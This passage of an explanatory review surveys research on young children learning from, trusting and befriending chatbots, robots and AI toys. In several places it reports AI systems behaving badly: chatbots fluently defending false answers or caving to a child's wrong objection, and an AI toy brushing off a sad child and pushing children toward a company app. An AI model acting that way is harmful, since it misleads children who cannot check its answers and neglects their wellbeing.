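These children also had unusually strong vocabularies, with half scoring above roughly the 83rd percentile for their age on a vocabulary test. In *Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues ran a similar four-group experiment with 148 children from less resourced families in Beijing, whose average age was nearly six. A chatbot again supported comprehension and word learning about as well as a person did, but the gain in comprehension was greater for children with stronger language skills. Chatbots may therefore be least helpful to children with weak language skills, even though these children have the most to gain from extra conversation.

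### A cartoon character that listens

Children can learn from television without any conversation. In a meta-analysis of 45 experiments, Hurwitz estimated that good educational programmes add the equivalent of about a month and a half of literacy learning. To show that interaction helps, an interactive programme therefore has to teach children more than a good non-interactive one does.

Xu (2022) tested a conversational AI with 77 children aged four to six. They watched an episode of the American science cartoon *Elinor Wonders Why* about how bees make honey and why some liquids are thicker than others. For 39 of the children, Elinor, the main character, asked nine questions and responded to the answers. If a child said nothing or gave an answer the software could not classify, she asked again in simpler words, often with answers to choose from. If that failed, she explained the answer. The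 children responded to 81 percent of her questions, in two or three words on average.

The Digital Wellness Lab's review, *Children & Artificial Intelligence*, reports that children who watched the interactive episode did better on a science test than those who saw the ordinary broadcast. But the interactive episode lasted 15 minutes instead of 11, and Elinor used some of the extra time to go over the science. The children may have learned more from the extra teaching than from the conversation.

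Some ordinary programmes imitate conversation. In *Dora the Explorer*, Dora asks a question, waits a few seconds and gives the same reply whatever the child has said. In *Artificial Intelligence Enhances Children’s Science Learning from Television Shows*, Xu, He and colleagues made a version of Elinor that worked this way, with the same questions as the responsive version. Children who watched the responsive version did better on the science test than those who watched the fixed-reply version or the broadcast. They also talked more, and more productively, than children who watched the fixed-reply version. An American Educational Research Association (AERA) summary of what appears to be the same trial gives its size as 240 children.

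The responsive character's advantage over the imitation is less certain than its advantage over the broadcast. The Digital Wellness Lab describes a 2023 report from the same project in which the advantage over the imitation was only marginally significant. The imitation also was not a yoked control. Its replies were generic, while the responsive character could correct a child's mistake, so the two differed in information as well as timing.

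Timing alone can keep children talking. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment by Carter and others with *Mickey Mouse Clubhouse*. Children answered 35 percent of Mickey's questions in the original programme, in which he waited ten seconds after each question before praising them. They answered 73 percent when a hidden experimenter triggered the praise as soon as they finished speaking. Mothers' well-timed smiles had a similar effect on babies' babbling.

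The character on the screen may matter less than responses to the child. In experiments with a maths game, a hidden experimenter controlled the replies that Dora, the on-screen character, gave to children aged four to six. The children solved the problems just as quickly when they heard a responsive voice but saw no character.

### Making up stories with a language model

The smart speaker and Elinor chose among replies that people had written in advance. A large language model can write its own replies, so it can respond to whatever story a child makes up. *Mathemyths* (2024) describes a system built on one such model, OpenAI's GPT-4. The system and a child take turns inventing a story, and the system includes six mathematical words: "sum", "estimate", "add", "subtract", "equal" and "half".

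In the trial, 35 children aged four to eight each made up two stories in about 12 minutes. Nineteen worked with the system, which spoke through a loudspeaker, and 16 with a trained researcher. Before and after the storytelling, the children defined the six words, recalled them, applied them to everyday situations and used them to describe a picture of fruit. The average score out of 36 rose from 17.1 to 19.5 among children who worked with the system and from 16.2 to 18.3 among those who worked with a researcher.

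The two gains were almost identical (P = 0.91), but with groups this small, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation. It is also unclear how much of either gain came from the stories, because no group took both tests without the stories in between. Every child took nearly the same test twice, and on half of the questions, children who could not recall a word chose from three options, so they could have learned something from the first test.

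*Mathemyths* also concludes that the AI had an advantage in teaching definitions, because definition scores rose significantly in the AI group but not in the human group. That difference in significance does not establish that the gains themselves differ, and the paper reports no direct comparison of the two groups on definitions.

The system understood 87 percent of what the children said. When one child said "knight", the system interpreted it as "night" and carried on with the wrong story until the child explained, "A knight with a sword." It also asked some odd questions, such as how the characters could use a cloud to speed up their journey. Children gave answers like "I don't know" to about 10 percent of its questions, compared with 2 percent of the researcher's. The language models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4 and would probably make fewer of these mistakes. That might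 make the stories easier to follow, but would not necessarily help children learn more mathematical words.

### Robots that teach foreign words

At 18 months, babies followed a robot's gaze to a toy but did not learn the word it taught. Preschool children do better. In a 2017 experiment by Westlund and colleagues, a robot or a person named unfamiliar animals while looking and leaning towards the right one. Children used the robot's cues just as well as the person's and remembered just as many names. Children have also learned some French words from a robot that talked about food in French while playing a food-choosing game with them.

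These experiments show that children can learn words from a robot, but not that the robot's body helps. In 2019, Vogt and colleagues published a Dutch trial that tested this with 194 children of about five, who had seven lessons in English vocabulary. Some learned with a robot and a tablet, and others with the tablet alone. Both groups learned and remembered similar numbers of words. The robot's gestures, which acted out the meanings of words, made no measurable difference either.

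The title of Küntay (2026), *Young Children Successfully Learn Second-Language Vocabulary from Robot Tutors*, states the encouraging part of this research. The Dutch result is compatible with it, since the children did learn from the robot. But a tablet taught just as much, which matters to a school deciding whether to buy a robot. The robot's lessons also used the tablet, which may have left the robot with little to add. A robot that taught through movement or by handling real objects might have more of an advantage.

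### Children say less to machines

The children in the smart-speaker experiment understood the story about equally well with either partner, but they gave the adult longer answers, averaging 4.8 words to the adult and 4.0 to the speaker. Nearly all of the difference came from the three harder questions, where answers averaged 7.8 words to the adult and 5.8 to the speaker. Answers to the adult also used a wider range of words and kept closer to the question. However, they were correct no more often, and children spoke slightly more clearly to the speaker.

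A study presented in April 2026, *Comparing Children’s Verbal Engagement with an Interactive Media Character and a Human*, found a similar pattern among 77 children aged four to seven who watched a video. Those who talked with an AI character gave shorter answers and used a marginally narrower range of words than those who talked with a person watching alongside them. The two groups did not differ in how often they answered, how accurate they were or how well they kept to the point. The study measured what children said during the video, so it does not show whether the longer answers helped them learn.

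In the *Mathemyths* trial, four- and five-year-olds gave answers of about the same length to the researcher and the machine. Six- to eight-year-olds' answers averaged about 10 words to the researcher and 6 to the machine. This difference was not statistically significant, but it would make sense if older children have a clearer idea of what machines can understand. They may also have found the odd questions harder to take seriously.

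Children sometimes say as much to a machine as to a person, or more. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which children made more relevant remarks to an animal character in a game than to a familiar person. In another, children spoke roughly as much to an on-screen avatar as to a person on a screen, though a hidden experimenter supplied the avatar's speech. Children may talk more to a character when it is part of the game they are playing. A smart speaker has no face to watch and gives no sign of interest while a child works out what to say.

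Shorter answers may not matter if the only aim is to understand the story. In the later analysis of the smart-speaker experiment, children talked more about unrelated things, such as wanting a snack, with the adult than with the speaker, and those who did so tended to understand the story less well. But dialogic reading is also meant to give children practice in explaining what they think, and they got less of that practice from the speaker, especially on the questions that required the most explanation. A difference of two words per answer is trivial in one session but could add up over a year of bedtime stories. None of these experiments followed children long enough to find out.

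### When the person has to follow the script

In nearly all the trials that compared a machine with a person, the person was a researcher whose part was tightly controlled. The adult in the smart-speaker experiment used the same script as the device, and the researcher in the *Mathemyths* trial followed a strict protocol. Nautilus' *When Kids Talk to Machines* (2024) objects that such trials compare machines with "humans who are behaving like machines". An attuned parent might connect the bears' boat trip with a holiday the child remembers, discuss whether the bears should own up to their mother, or read more dramatically when the child grows restless, but a script allows for little of this. The article describes the human partner in the reading experiment as a parent, but it was an experimenter the children had just met, which strengthens the objection.

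The researchers had good reason to use a script. If a parent had improvised and the child had learned more, the advantage might have come from the parent's presence, better questions or more talk. The script gave both partners the same words, so the researchers could test whether it mattered who said them. Yoked controls follow similar logic.

The smart-speaker experiment suggests that a few prepared questions help a child understand a story, and that a machine can ask them with much of the benefit of a stranger asking them. It did not measure what a child would lose if the machine replaced a parent, which is closer to what most parents want to know. Parents might not do better than the machine on the same test. Xu and colleagues point out that many parents read straight through without asking anything, and children whose adult reader did this scored lower than those questioned by the speaker.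 A fair test would include parents reading as they normally do, and some would probably do worse than the script while others did much better.

A comprehension test would also not measure everything a parent adds. A conversation about owning up may teach a child something about honesty without improving their memory of where the bears sailed, and researchers would have to test more than story comprehension to detect that.

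Some of the same researchers have since designed software that involves parents. Nautilus describes a version of Rosita, a *Sesame Street* character, that reads to bilingual families in English or Spanish. Rosita asks the child about the story and also asks "family questions" that prompt parents and children to talk about their own lives. Such a tool could provide prepared questions while parents supply the memories and opinions. It might also reduce the risk of displacing parents, if they stay and join in.

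### Lasting knowledge and practice at conversation

Most of these trials tested children within minutes of the lesson. A child who remembers the broken seashell at the end of the story may have forgotten it a week later, and answering questions about one book may not improve the child's language in general. The Dutch robot trial is better evidence of retention, because the researchers tested the children again later and found they had retained English words. Conventional dialogic reading programmes, which typically run for four to eight weeks, have improved children's vocabulary and storytelling. A machine might do the same over that period, but a single 20-minute session can't show whether it would.

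Learning what a machine teaches is also different from learning to converse. Conversation involves noticing and correcting the other person's misunderstandings, as the child with the knight did. Children seem less inclined to do this with machines. In an experiment by Li and colleagues with four- to eight-year-olds, a storytelling system built on generative AI misunderstood children more often than a human partner did, and the children were less likely to correct it. Many went along with the machine's version of the story. The Digital Wellness Lab cites similar evidence from an experiment in which children talked to a voice assistant or to a person they could only hear.

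Better speech recognition would reduce misunderstandings, which should help with the lesson but would also give children less practice at correcting them. Children who talk a great deal with family and friends may still get that practice. For those who do not, a machine that is easier to talk to could be worse preparation for talking to people, even if it teaches more words.

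## Whom do children believe and copy when a machine speaks?

Learning from others is quick but risky because the learner doesn't check everything. A child who accepts a wrong fact from a machine may keep it for years, though going along with a machine's mistake in a made-up story does no harm. Children limit the risk through selective trust, which means accepting information from some sources and not others based on how reliable they seem.

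*Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the standard test. A child watches two people name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. The two then give different names to an object the child has never seen, and the child has to choose between them. From about age four, children tend to side with the person who was right before.

Children consider more than a speaker's past accuracy when deciding whom to learn from. According to Nautilus, they learn more quickly from a confident speaker than from one who sounds unsure, and more quickly from a familiar teacher or someone with their own accent. They also learn more readily from someone wearing an apron in their own team's colour. Some of these cues have little to do with knowledge, and a software designer could imitate several of them.

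### An accurate machine or a mistaken person

PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* describes an experiment by Stower, Kappas and Sommer in which children had two informants, a person and a robot. When only one had been reliable, children preferred to ask that one and accept its answers. When both had been reliable, they chose the robot more often. Younger children tended to prefer the robot, while older children increasingly preferred the person, especially when the person had been reliable.

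Children are more willing to trust an inaccurate person when they meet only one informant. In *Living in a digital ecology*, Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025) paired each of 180 Chinese preschoolers, with an average age of just over four, with a voice assistant, robot or person that was either accurate or inaccurate. The children believed a machine only if it had been accurate, but tended to believe a person either way. Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, ran a similar test with 120 Singaporean children aged three to five. Only the younger ones trusted an inaccurate person more than an inaccurate robot. These results are compatible with the first, because a child with one informant has no better source and may not like to contradict an adult.

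In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) tracked trust from one answer to the next. Over a video call, 168 American children aged four to seven played a guessing game with a recorded partner, either a woman or a small humanoid robot called Nao. On each of eight turns, the partner suggested one of three made-up names for a strange object, the child chose a name, and the experimenter announced the answer. The partner was right on the first four turns and wrong on the last four.

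On the first turn, before the children had any evidence of their partner's accuracy, 61 percent followed the woman and 62 percent followed the robot. Children who guessed would have agreed with their partner a third of the time. Trust grew after two right answers. One mistake had little effect on trust, and between 57 and 68 percent in each condition still followed the partner on the next turn. After a second mistake, agreement fell to roughly the level of guessing or below.

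Older children followed both partners less. They also judged a robot that only admitted a mistake more harshly than younger children did, but they trusted an apologetic robot more than a woman who gave the same apology. That last result comes from one of several exploratory comparisons (P = 0.034), so it may not replicate.

Researchers disagree about whether a child has to credit a robot with a mind before trusting it. An earlier study of young children, summarised by the British Psychological Society, concluded that accuracy was not enough unless the child also saw the robot as able to think. Flanagan and colleagues found no such link, but children in their game trusted the robot more if they believed it knew a lot of answers. *The Minds That Matter* reports, however, that children rated robots as better sources of information and better company when an experimenter had described them as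 having some mental capacity. A toy company can describe a toy that way whether or not it answers questions correctly.

### Facts from a device, personal questions for a person

Children also learn which questions suit a machine. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022) compared 40 children aged four and five with 40 aged seven and eight. The older children trusted a voice assistant more for facts and a person more for personal information about the experimenter. Girouard (2021) reports in *Is the Device Always Right?* that younger children trusted the device even for the personal information, which it had no obvious way of obtaining.

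Children may still believe a teacher over a device on factual questions. iPhone in Canada's *Study Shows Kids are Skeptical About Amazon Alexa's Answers* describes an experiment in which Chinese children aged five to eight heard a voice assistant and their teacher disagree about questions such as how long Mars takes to orbit the sun. They overwhelmingly believed the teacher, even when the teacher was wrong. *Children prefer to learn from smart devices* (Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) found that 30 children aged five and six would rather learn about obscure animals from an Amazon Echo than from a person, but didn't trust the device more.

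Children value expertise when they have questions about their health. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, Murugavel and Girouard asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would rather consult about their own health. They found that 98 percent preferred a doctor to a chatbot, but only 60 percent preferred an ordinary grown-up to a chatbot. Some of those who chose the grown-up mentioned knowing the person or feeling comfortable with them. A worried child without a doctor at hand is more likely to face the second choice, in which two in five children preferred the chatbot.

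### Giving in to three robots

People sometimes repeat a claim they don't believe because everyone around them has just made it. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say which of three lines matched another in length, after his accomplices had all given the same wrong answer. The task was easy, but the students repeated the wrong answer on 32 percent of those trials.

In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) repeated the test with robots as the accomplices. At a primary school in Plymouth, England, 21 children aged seven to nine judged the lines alone, and 22 did so after hearing three Nao robots answer. The robots sometimes looked at the child after answering, and were unanimously wrong on 12 of the 18 trials.

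On the 12 trials where the robots answered wrongly, the published statistics imply that children who were alone got about 87 percent right and children with the robots about 75 percent. In the robot group, 74 percent of the wrong answers matched the robots' answer, compared with about half if the errors had been random. The children therefore repeated the robots' mistake on about 18 percent of these trials. When the robots were right, children with them did no worse than children who were alone, so the robots weren't simply distracting them.

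Among sixty adults who took the same test, those who sat with three human accomplices gave more wrong answers than those who were alone, but those who sat with the robots did not. An earlier experiment by Brandstetter and colleagues, with four Nao robots, had also found that adults conformed to people and not to robots. The result for adults has this independent support, but the result for children rests on 43 pupils at a single school. The evidence for children is also a little weaker than the reported P value of 0.002 suggests, because the analysis appears to treat each child's 12 answers as independent.

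The experiment had no group of children who sat with other children, so it can't show whether robots exert as much pressure as classmates. Vollmer told Bower, of *Science News*, that children may see a robot as a social character. The children may also have deferred to the adult who brought the robots and treated them as participants.

In Flanagan's game, children largely stopped following a robot after two mistakes, yet in Plymouth some gave in to robots that were repeatedly and visibly wrong. The difference may be that the children in the game heard the correct answer after every turn and faced only one partner. The Plymouth children also had to answer aloud. Adults in tests like Asch's tend to resist the group if they can write their answers privately, so a child who named the wrong line may have known which one was right.

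### Copying actions, manners and risks

Children who are shown how to open a puzzle box by a person often copy every step, including ones that plainly do nothing. This makes sense if needless steps are sometimes customs, which a child has to learn to fit in. Flanagan and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Sommer and others as evidence that children also imitate robots, though less than they imitate people. A robot may be a less obvious guide to how people in the child's community do things.

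Parents often worry more about manners, since a voice assistant works without a "please". In a 2024 interview with the Harvard Graduate School of Education, Ying Xu, who ran the smart-speaker and Elinor experiments, said researchers did not yet know how such commands affect children's politeness.

One small experiment suggests that children don't carry such habits into every conversation. In 2021 a team led by Alexis Hiniker at the University of Washington had a software agent teach 22 children aged 5 to 10 to say "bungo" when it talked too slowly. Most then tried the word on a parent, often as a joke, but they rarely used it with a researcher who spoke slowly. They seem to have treated it as a way of talking to machines that they could share with family for fun. However, an invented word is easy to keep separate from ordinary speech, and a single session can't show whether leaving out "please"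 several times a day for years affects how a child talks to people.

The clearest evidence on risk-taking comes from adults. In another 2021 experiment, led by Yaniv Hanoch, students pumped up a virtual balloon that earned them money until it burst. They took more risks when a robot encouraged them than when it stayed silent or wasn't there. Adults can evidently resist robots on a question about lines with an obvious answer, yet still respond to their encouragement when the right choice is unclear. The balloon experiment didn't include children, who might be more easily swayed.

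### Fluent answers and easy agreement

In the standard test, children can identify the unreliable speaker because they already know what an apple is, but they usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know. *AI just keeps guessing* (2025) notes that children are more likely to overtrust AI on unfamiliar subjects, and gives the example of children who accepted ChatGPT's wrong answer to a multiplication problem because its steps looked logical.

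Hesitation also does little to help children spot a machine's mistakes, because AI can sound confident when it is completely wrong. Brookings (2026) warns parents about this and cites a test in which about a third of an OpenAI model's answers to factual questions about people contained false information. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but this doesn't necessarily make it easier for a child to know when to trust them. If two right answers are enough to raise a child's trust in a partner, hundreds may leave the child unprepared for a wrong one.

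Children can also check a claim by challenging it. At three, the niece of the *Nautilus* article's author often responded to new facts by asking, "How do you know?" A person who is guessing may falter at this question, but a chatbot can fluently justify a false answer. It may also back down too easily. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) points out that when a chatbot changes its answer after an objection, students can't tell whether it has corrected a mistake or is merely agreeing with them. A child who wrongly insists that whales are fish may get an apology instead of an explanation. This could be a bigger problem if older children really are more forgiving of machines that apologise.

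A teacher interviewed for *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025) described pupils picking up misconceptions from ChatGPT at home and believing them because "the computer said it". Teachers in the study worried most about children using such software where no adult could correct it.

Children can question a chatbot when they have the means to check what it says. In *Do You Trust It... or Check It?*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) built a biology game in which a language model gave 12 children aged eight to ten a partly wrong explanation. In the 11 usable sessions, one child accepted it, three looked for evidence, five questioned it and two made no choice. Of the five who questioned it, three identified the conceptual error, one pointed to evidence in the game and one simply disagreed.

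This is encouraging, but the children had read a card about the topic and made their own judgement before the model gave its explanation. The screen then displayed clues and offered "question" and "seek evidence" as options. An ordinary chatbot doesn't include these steps or prompts, so the experiment is better evidence for the game's design than for how children behave at home.

### Short lessons about AI

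In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 115 children and teenagers build their own chatbots during courses that taught, among other things, that AI can make up facts. Participants used scales from 1 to 3 to set how confident their chatbot should sound and how open it should be about its limits.

| Builders | Chatbots | Average confidence | Average openness about limits |
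|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary school | 44 | 2.68 | 2.18 |
| Middle school (10–13) | 58 | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| High school (14–18) | 17 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

In surveys, the two older groups reported knowing more about AI's errors after the course than before. Even so, the middle-school pupils usually made their chatbots sound very confident. Ten of the 34 chatbots they built for fun were designed to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One pupil who had made such a chatbot, as well as a serious one, called both trustworthy because "they both do what they're meant to do pretty well". This pupil judged a machine trustworthy if it worked as designed, which is a poor guide to whether its answers are true.

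Age may not explain the differences in the table, because the three groups took different courses in different settings. Children who choose a confident voice for their own chatbot also may not believe someone else's. Ozturk and colleagues cite work in which children became more sceptical of devices after training machine-learning models themselves, and an experiment in which learners accepted fewer wrong answers when a chatbot expressed uncertainty. Having chatbots express uncertainty may therefore protect children from wrong answers even if they have never had a lesson about the software.

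A trial with adults shows why studies of AI lessons need a comparison group. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model in training and 133 had a different session. The first group scored higher on knowledge of AI (55.2 points against 51.4), but trust in AI fell in both groups, possibly because both sessions discussed its limitations. Without the second group, the fall in trust might have looked like an effect of the role-play.

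Lower trust isn't always an improvement. A child who leaves a lesson doubting everything a chatbot says will reject its right answers along with its wrong ones. A good test of a lesson would give children right and wrong answers on subjects they don't already know, and measure whether they had become better at telling them apart.

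## What happens when children befriend robots, AI toys and AI companions?

Children can doubt what a robot tells them and still want to hug it. Harlow showed that a young animal can grow attached to something as simple as a block of wood covered in cloth. It is harder to find out how befriending a machine affects a child, because researchers would need to know how the child gets on with people over the following months and years, and how the child would have got on without the machine. Most researchers have only watched children play with a robot or toy once or twice.

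### Five months in a toddlers' classroom

Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan followed children for longer in *Socialization between toddlers and robots at an early childhood education center* (2007). In 2005 they put QRIO, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, in a university nursery in San Diego for 45 sessions over five months, averaging 50 minutes each. About a dozen toddlers could wander between QRIO's room, another room and a playground, so they could easily ignore the robot.

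Researchers at the time spoke of a "10-hour barrier" because people seldom spent more than ten hours in total with a commercial robot before losing interest. To measure how well the toddlers and QRIO got on, five students watched videos of 15 sessions and turned a dial to rate the interaction from moment to moment. Their ratings rose over the first 27 sessions, by which time QRIO had spent more than 20 hours in the classroom.

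At first the robot, QRIO, seemed unresponsive. When its operator tried to make it wave at a child who came near, the child had gone by the time it raised its hand. From the eleventh session, QRIO giggled as soon as anyone touched its head. Tanaka and colleagues thought this simple contingency was the breakthrough because it showed the toddlers that the robot was responding to them. The giggle often started a spell of play. The study had no yoked control, such as a period in which the robot giggled at random, so the sound itself may have been part of the attraction.

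The toddlers lost interest when the robot, QRIO, became predictable. In six sessions it danced to the same song 20 times in a row, and the ratings dropped within minutes. An expensive choreographed dance did no better than a simple program that moved the robot in response to what its cameras detected. The ratings recovered only in the last three sessions, after the researchers restored QRIO's full range of behaviour.

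The toddlers also changed how they touched the robot. By the end they mostly touched its hands and arms, as they did with each other, and the paper reports an almost perfect correlation between the two patterns. However, the published percentages suggest that the toddlers' pattern with each other came from only 17 deliberate touches, divided among five parts of the body, so the gradual change over 45 sessions is better evidence than the correlation.

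The toddlers were often rough with an inanimate toy robot that looked similar, but never with QRIO. When QRIO lay down at the end of a session with its battery running low, they often put a blanket over it and said "night-night". In the early weeks, some cried when it fell over, but after a month they were helping it up instead. Their teachers had encouraged this gentleness. The researchers had advised the teachers to tell the children not to worry about falls, but the teachers taught the children to be careful anyway, so that they wouldn't learn that it was fine to push each other over.

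Tanaka and colleagues concluded that the toddlers had bonded with the robot and come to treat it more as a peer than as a toy. The evidence that they treated it as a peer is stronger than the evidence that they bonded with it. Nobody tested whether a frightened toddler would run to QRIO for comfort, as Harlow tested his monkeys, or whether the children missed it when it left. The study also had no comparison classroom without a robot, and toddlers change a great deal in five months, so they may have become gentler and more sociable with everyone.

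### Feelings, fairness and a closet

Older children can explain what they think a robot is. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues had 90 American children aged 9, 12 or 15 interact with a humanoid robot called Robovie for 15 minutes. It shook hands, talked about coral, played a guessing game and asked for a hug, which 94 percent of the children gave.

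An experimenter then interrupted the game during Robovie's turn and said it had to go into the closet. The robot objected that this was unfair, that her remarks had hurt its feelings and that it was scared of the dark. She put it in the closet anyway. Another experimenter interviewed each child for 50 minutes about what had happened.

| Child's view | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
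| Robovie could be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| I could trust Robovie with a secret | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| It was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |
| Robovie was right that stopping its turn was unfair | 90% | 100% | 73% |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13% | 20% | 10% |

Most of the children therefore accepted the idea of a friend that somebody could own and sell. When asked whether Robovie was alive, 38 percent would not say yes or no, and one called it "half living, half not". Their moral concern for Robovie was also limited, as 54 percent said it was wrong to put it in the closet, compared with 98 percent for a person in a similar situation. At most 4 percent said anything to the robot while it was being sent away, perhaps because an adult was in charge.

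These comparisons make the answers easier to interpret than those in earlier research with AIBO, a robot dog. In one AIBO study, 76 percent of children gave the robot some moral standing, compared with 86 percent for a live dog. But some of the questions were about whether it was all right to throw AIBO away or destroy it, and a child might say no because it would be a waste. In the Robovie study, by contrast, every child thought it was fine to put a broom in a closet.

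The children had also just heard Robovie object to being put in the closet and say it was frightened. Researchers had written these protests in advance and controlled the robot remotely, but 81 percent of the children rejected the suggestion that a person was operating it. The study had no version in which Robovie went into the closet without protest, so it can't show how much of the children's sympathy came from the robot's body, its friendliness or its claim to be frightened. A company can program a toy to say it has feelings.

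### Hugs for Gabbo

Robovie needed a hidden operator to hold a conversation. AI toys now converse using a language model, and companies market many of them as friends. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a study published in March 2026. In it, Emily Goodacre, Jenny Gibson and their colleagues filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a soft toy made by the company Curio. The children were aged three to five, according to Wilcox's *The sinister future of AI toys*. After each session, the researchers interviewed the child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the child talk. They also surveyed people who work with young children and held discussions with them and with 19 leaders of children's charities.

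Children hugged and kissed Gabbo and said they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. When a five-year-old said "I love you", the toy answered, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", Gabbo misheard and replied that it was "a happy little bot" and wanted to keep the fun going. The researchers worry that this may have signalled that the child's sadness was unimportant.

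Gabbo was also bad at pretend play. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026) adds that when a child told Gabbo to go to sleep, it replied that it did not sleep. An ordinary teddy bear would have caused neither problem, because the child plays both parts. *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (Brookings, 2026) cites the rule that a good toy is 90 percent child and 10 percent toy; a toy that contradicts the child's story leaves less of the play to the child.

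Some of these failures came from poor speech recognition or a clumsy safety filter, and better software may fix them. But it wouldn't resolve Goodacre's main concern, that children who are just learning what friendship means may tell a toy about their feelings instead of telling an adult. If the toy responds badly, the child gets comfort from neither. A toy that responded well would hurt the child less in the moment, but it might give the child less reason to go to an adult, who could find out why the child was sad and help.

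It is also unclear what a three-year-old means by telling a toy "I love you". Goodacre points out that the child may just be using a vivid imagination. Children kiss ordinary toys too, so the kisses alone don't show that they think Gabbo is different from a bear that can't talk. To test that, researchers would need to watch the same children with an ordinary soft toy, or with Gabbo switched off.

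### From curiosity to hostility

Older children can be much less affectionate. In October 2025, eight children aged 6 to 11 spent two sessions at the University of Washington with Gabbo and two other Curio toys, Grem and Grok. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) report that the children began by asking the toys what they might ask a new classmate, such as their name, birthday and favourite number. One girl did hug a toy after it said its favourite number was seven, and another child tickled its toes and was disappointed that nothing happened.

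The children soon became frustrated. The toys stopped talking only if a child used the exact phrase "go to sleep", so "go to bed" had no effect. One boy complained that his toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". A girl who asked for a story and told the toy to continue got silence or a question about what she would like to do today. The toys also sent children to the company's app, which two boys described as "advertising".

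The children then started looking for the toys' limits. One was delighted when a toy failed to understand a nonsensical sum. Another found it "weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12". The children called the toys ugly, dumb and evil, and joked about throwing them in the ocean. One boy repeatedly said he wanted to kill Grok. The toys stayed friendly and often apologised.

Dangol and colleagues argue that the children became more hostile partly because the toys never objected. A classmate who was insulted would get upset, answer back or leave, and a child learns something from that. But the study didn't include a toy that objected, so this remains a hypothesis. Children have also hit and shouted at other robots, and pretend aggression is common in ordinary play. The toys also constantly interrupted and failed to listen, which would have annoyed the children however the toys responded to insults.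 In the San Diego nursery, the teachers set limits on how children treated QRIO, which suggests that social feedback about a machine doesn't have to come from the machine.

The children also completed comic strips about imaginary problems with a toy. In one, the toy repeated a child's secret to the family. One boy drew himself throwing it in the trash, while a girl wanted an apology and decided to tell it no more secrets. In another, the toy had forgotten a child's friends and asked for $4.99 a month to extend its memory, and the girl completing the strip haggled over the price. Many of the children evidently held the toy to the standards they would apply to a person, even though they knew it was a product.

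In a larger study, children usually responded with patience rather than hostility. In *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 76 children aged seven to nine brought a toy to school and designed an AI character based on it over two weeks. They mostly gave the characters kind personalities and supportive roles, along with rules about how to treat people. When a character behaved in a way they hadn't intended, they typically corrected it, kept trying or tested it again, and few went back to change its settings. They may have been more patient because they were talking to a version of a toy they already liked, during lessons led by a teacher.

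### What 14 children can tell us

Goodacre's team kept its study small to examine each child's play closely, and the Washington researchers describe their findings as formative ideas that shouldn't be generalised statistically. Such studies are still good for discovery, because a single recording can prove that a toy on sale can answer "I love you" with a reminder about guidelines. Parents and manufacturers can act on that without waiting for a larger sample.

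These two studies can't show how common any behavior is. If one child in a random sample of 14 does something, the 95 percent confidence interval for the proportion of all such children who would do it runs from less than 1 percent to about 34 percent. If none of eight children does it, the true proportion could be as high as 37 percent. Neither sample was random. The Cambridge team worked with families from disadvantaged areas through a charity. The Washington children belonged to a group that regularly helps researchers design technology, and the researchers had asked them what they disliked about the toys. The comic strips all began with a moment designed to be awkward, so it isn't surprising that many endings were angry.

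In a brief study, researchers can also mistake a first reaction for a lasting one. If Tanaka and colleagues had stopped after two sessions, they would have seen a robot that seemed unresponsive and missed almost everything they later reported. A child who finds a toy annoying for an hour may abandon it, or may learn its quirks and grow fond of it. Neither study followed children at home to find out, and neither measured whether playing with the toy changed how a child behaved with other people.

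*A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys in the early years* found only seven studies of such toys for children aged five and under among 346 search results. It found little to no evidence about the toys' effects on education, development or mental health. Spichak notes that all seven studies appeared between 2019 and 2022, before language models spread widely, and that only one of the toys, a penguin-shaped reading robot called Luka, is commercially available.

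### What families are buying

Spichak's news report in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* gives an estimate of 22 million AI toys sold worldwide in 2025, 10 million of them meant to be educational. According to *The New Wild West of AI Kids' Toys*, more than 1,500 AI toy companies had registered in China by October 2025. We can't tell from sales figures how long children keep playing with the toys, or whether they talk to them as friends or use them to look up facts.

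Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026) reports that nearly half of American parents of young children had bought an AI toy or considered buying one, though this could include many who decided against it. The research firm SSRS says the survey covered 1,004 parents of children aged eight or under in December 2025. Most of the parents did not want an AI toy to be their child's friend, but nearly one in five did.

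Some parents may hope that a toy will help a shy child. Dana Suskind told Spichak that children who are anxious about reading find it easier to read to a social robot, but that they still have to learn to read in front of people. The same may be true of talking. A shy child might use a robot to practise for conversations with people, or to avoid having them. The 2022 paper *Do Robotic Tutors Compromise the Social-Emotional Development of Children?* reports that robots have prompted children to share but may also prompt aggression, and that researchers have rarely studied how a trait such as shyness changes a robot's influence.

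### Teenagers and AI companions

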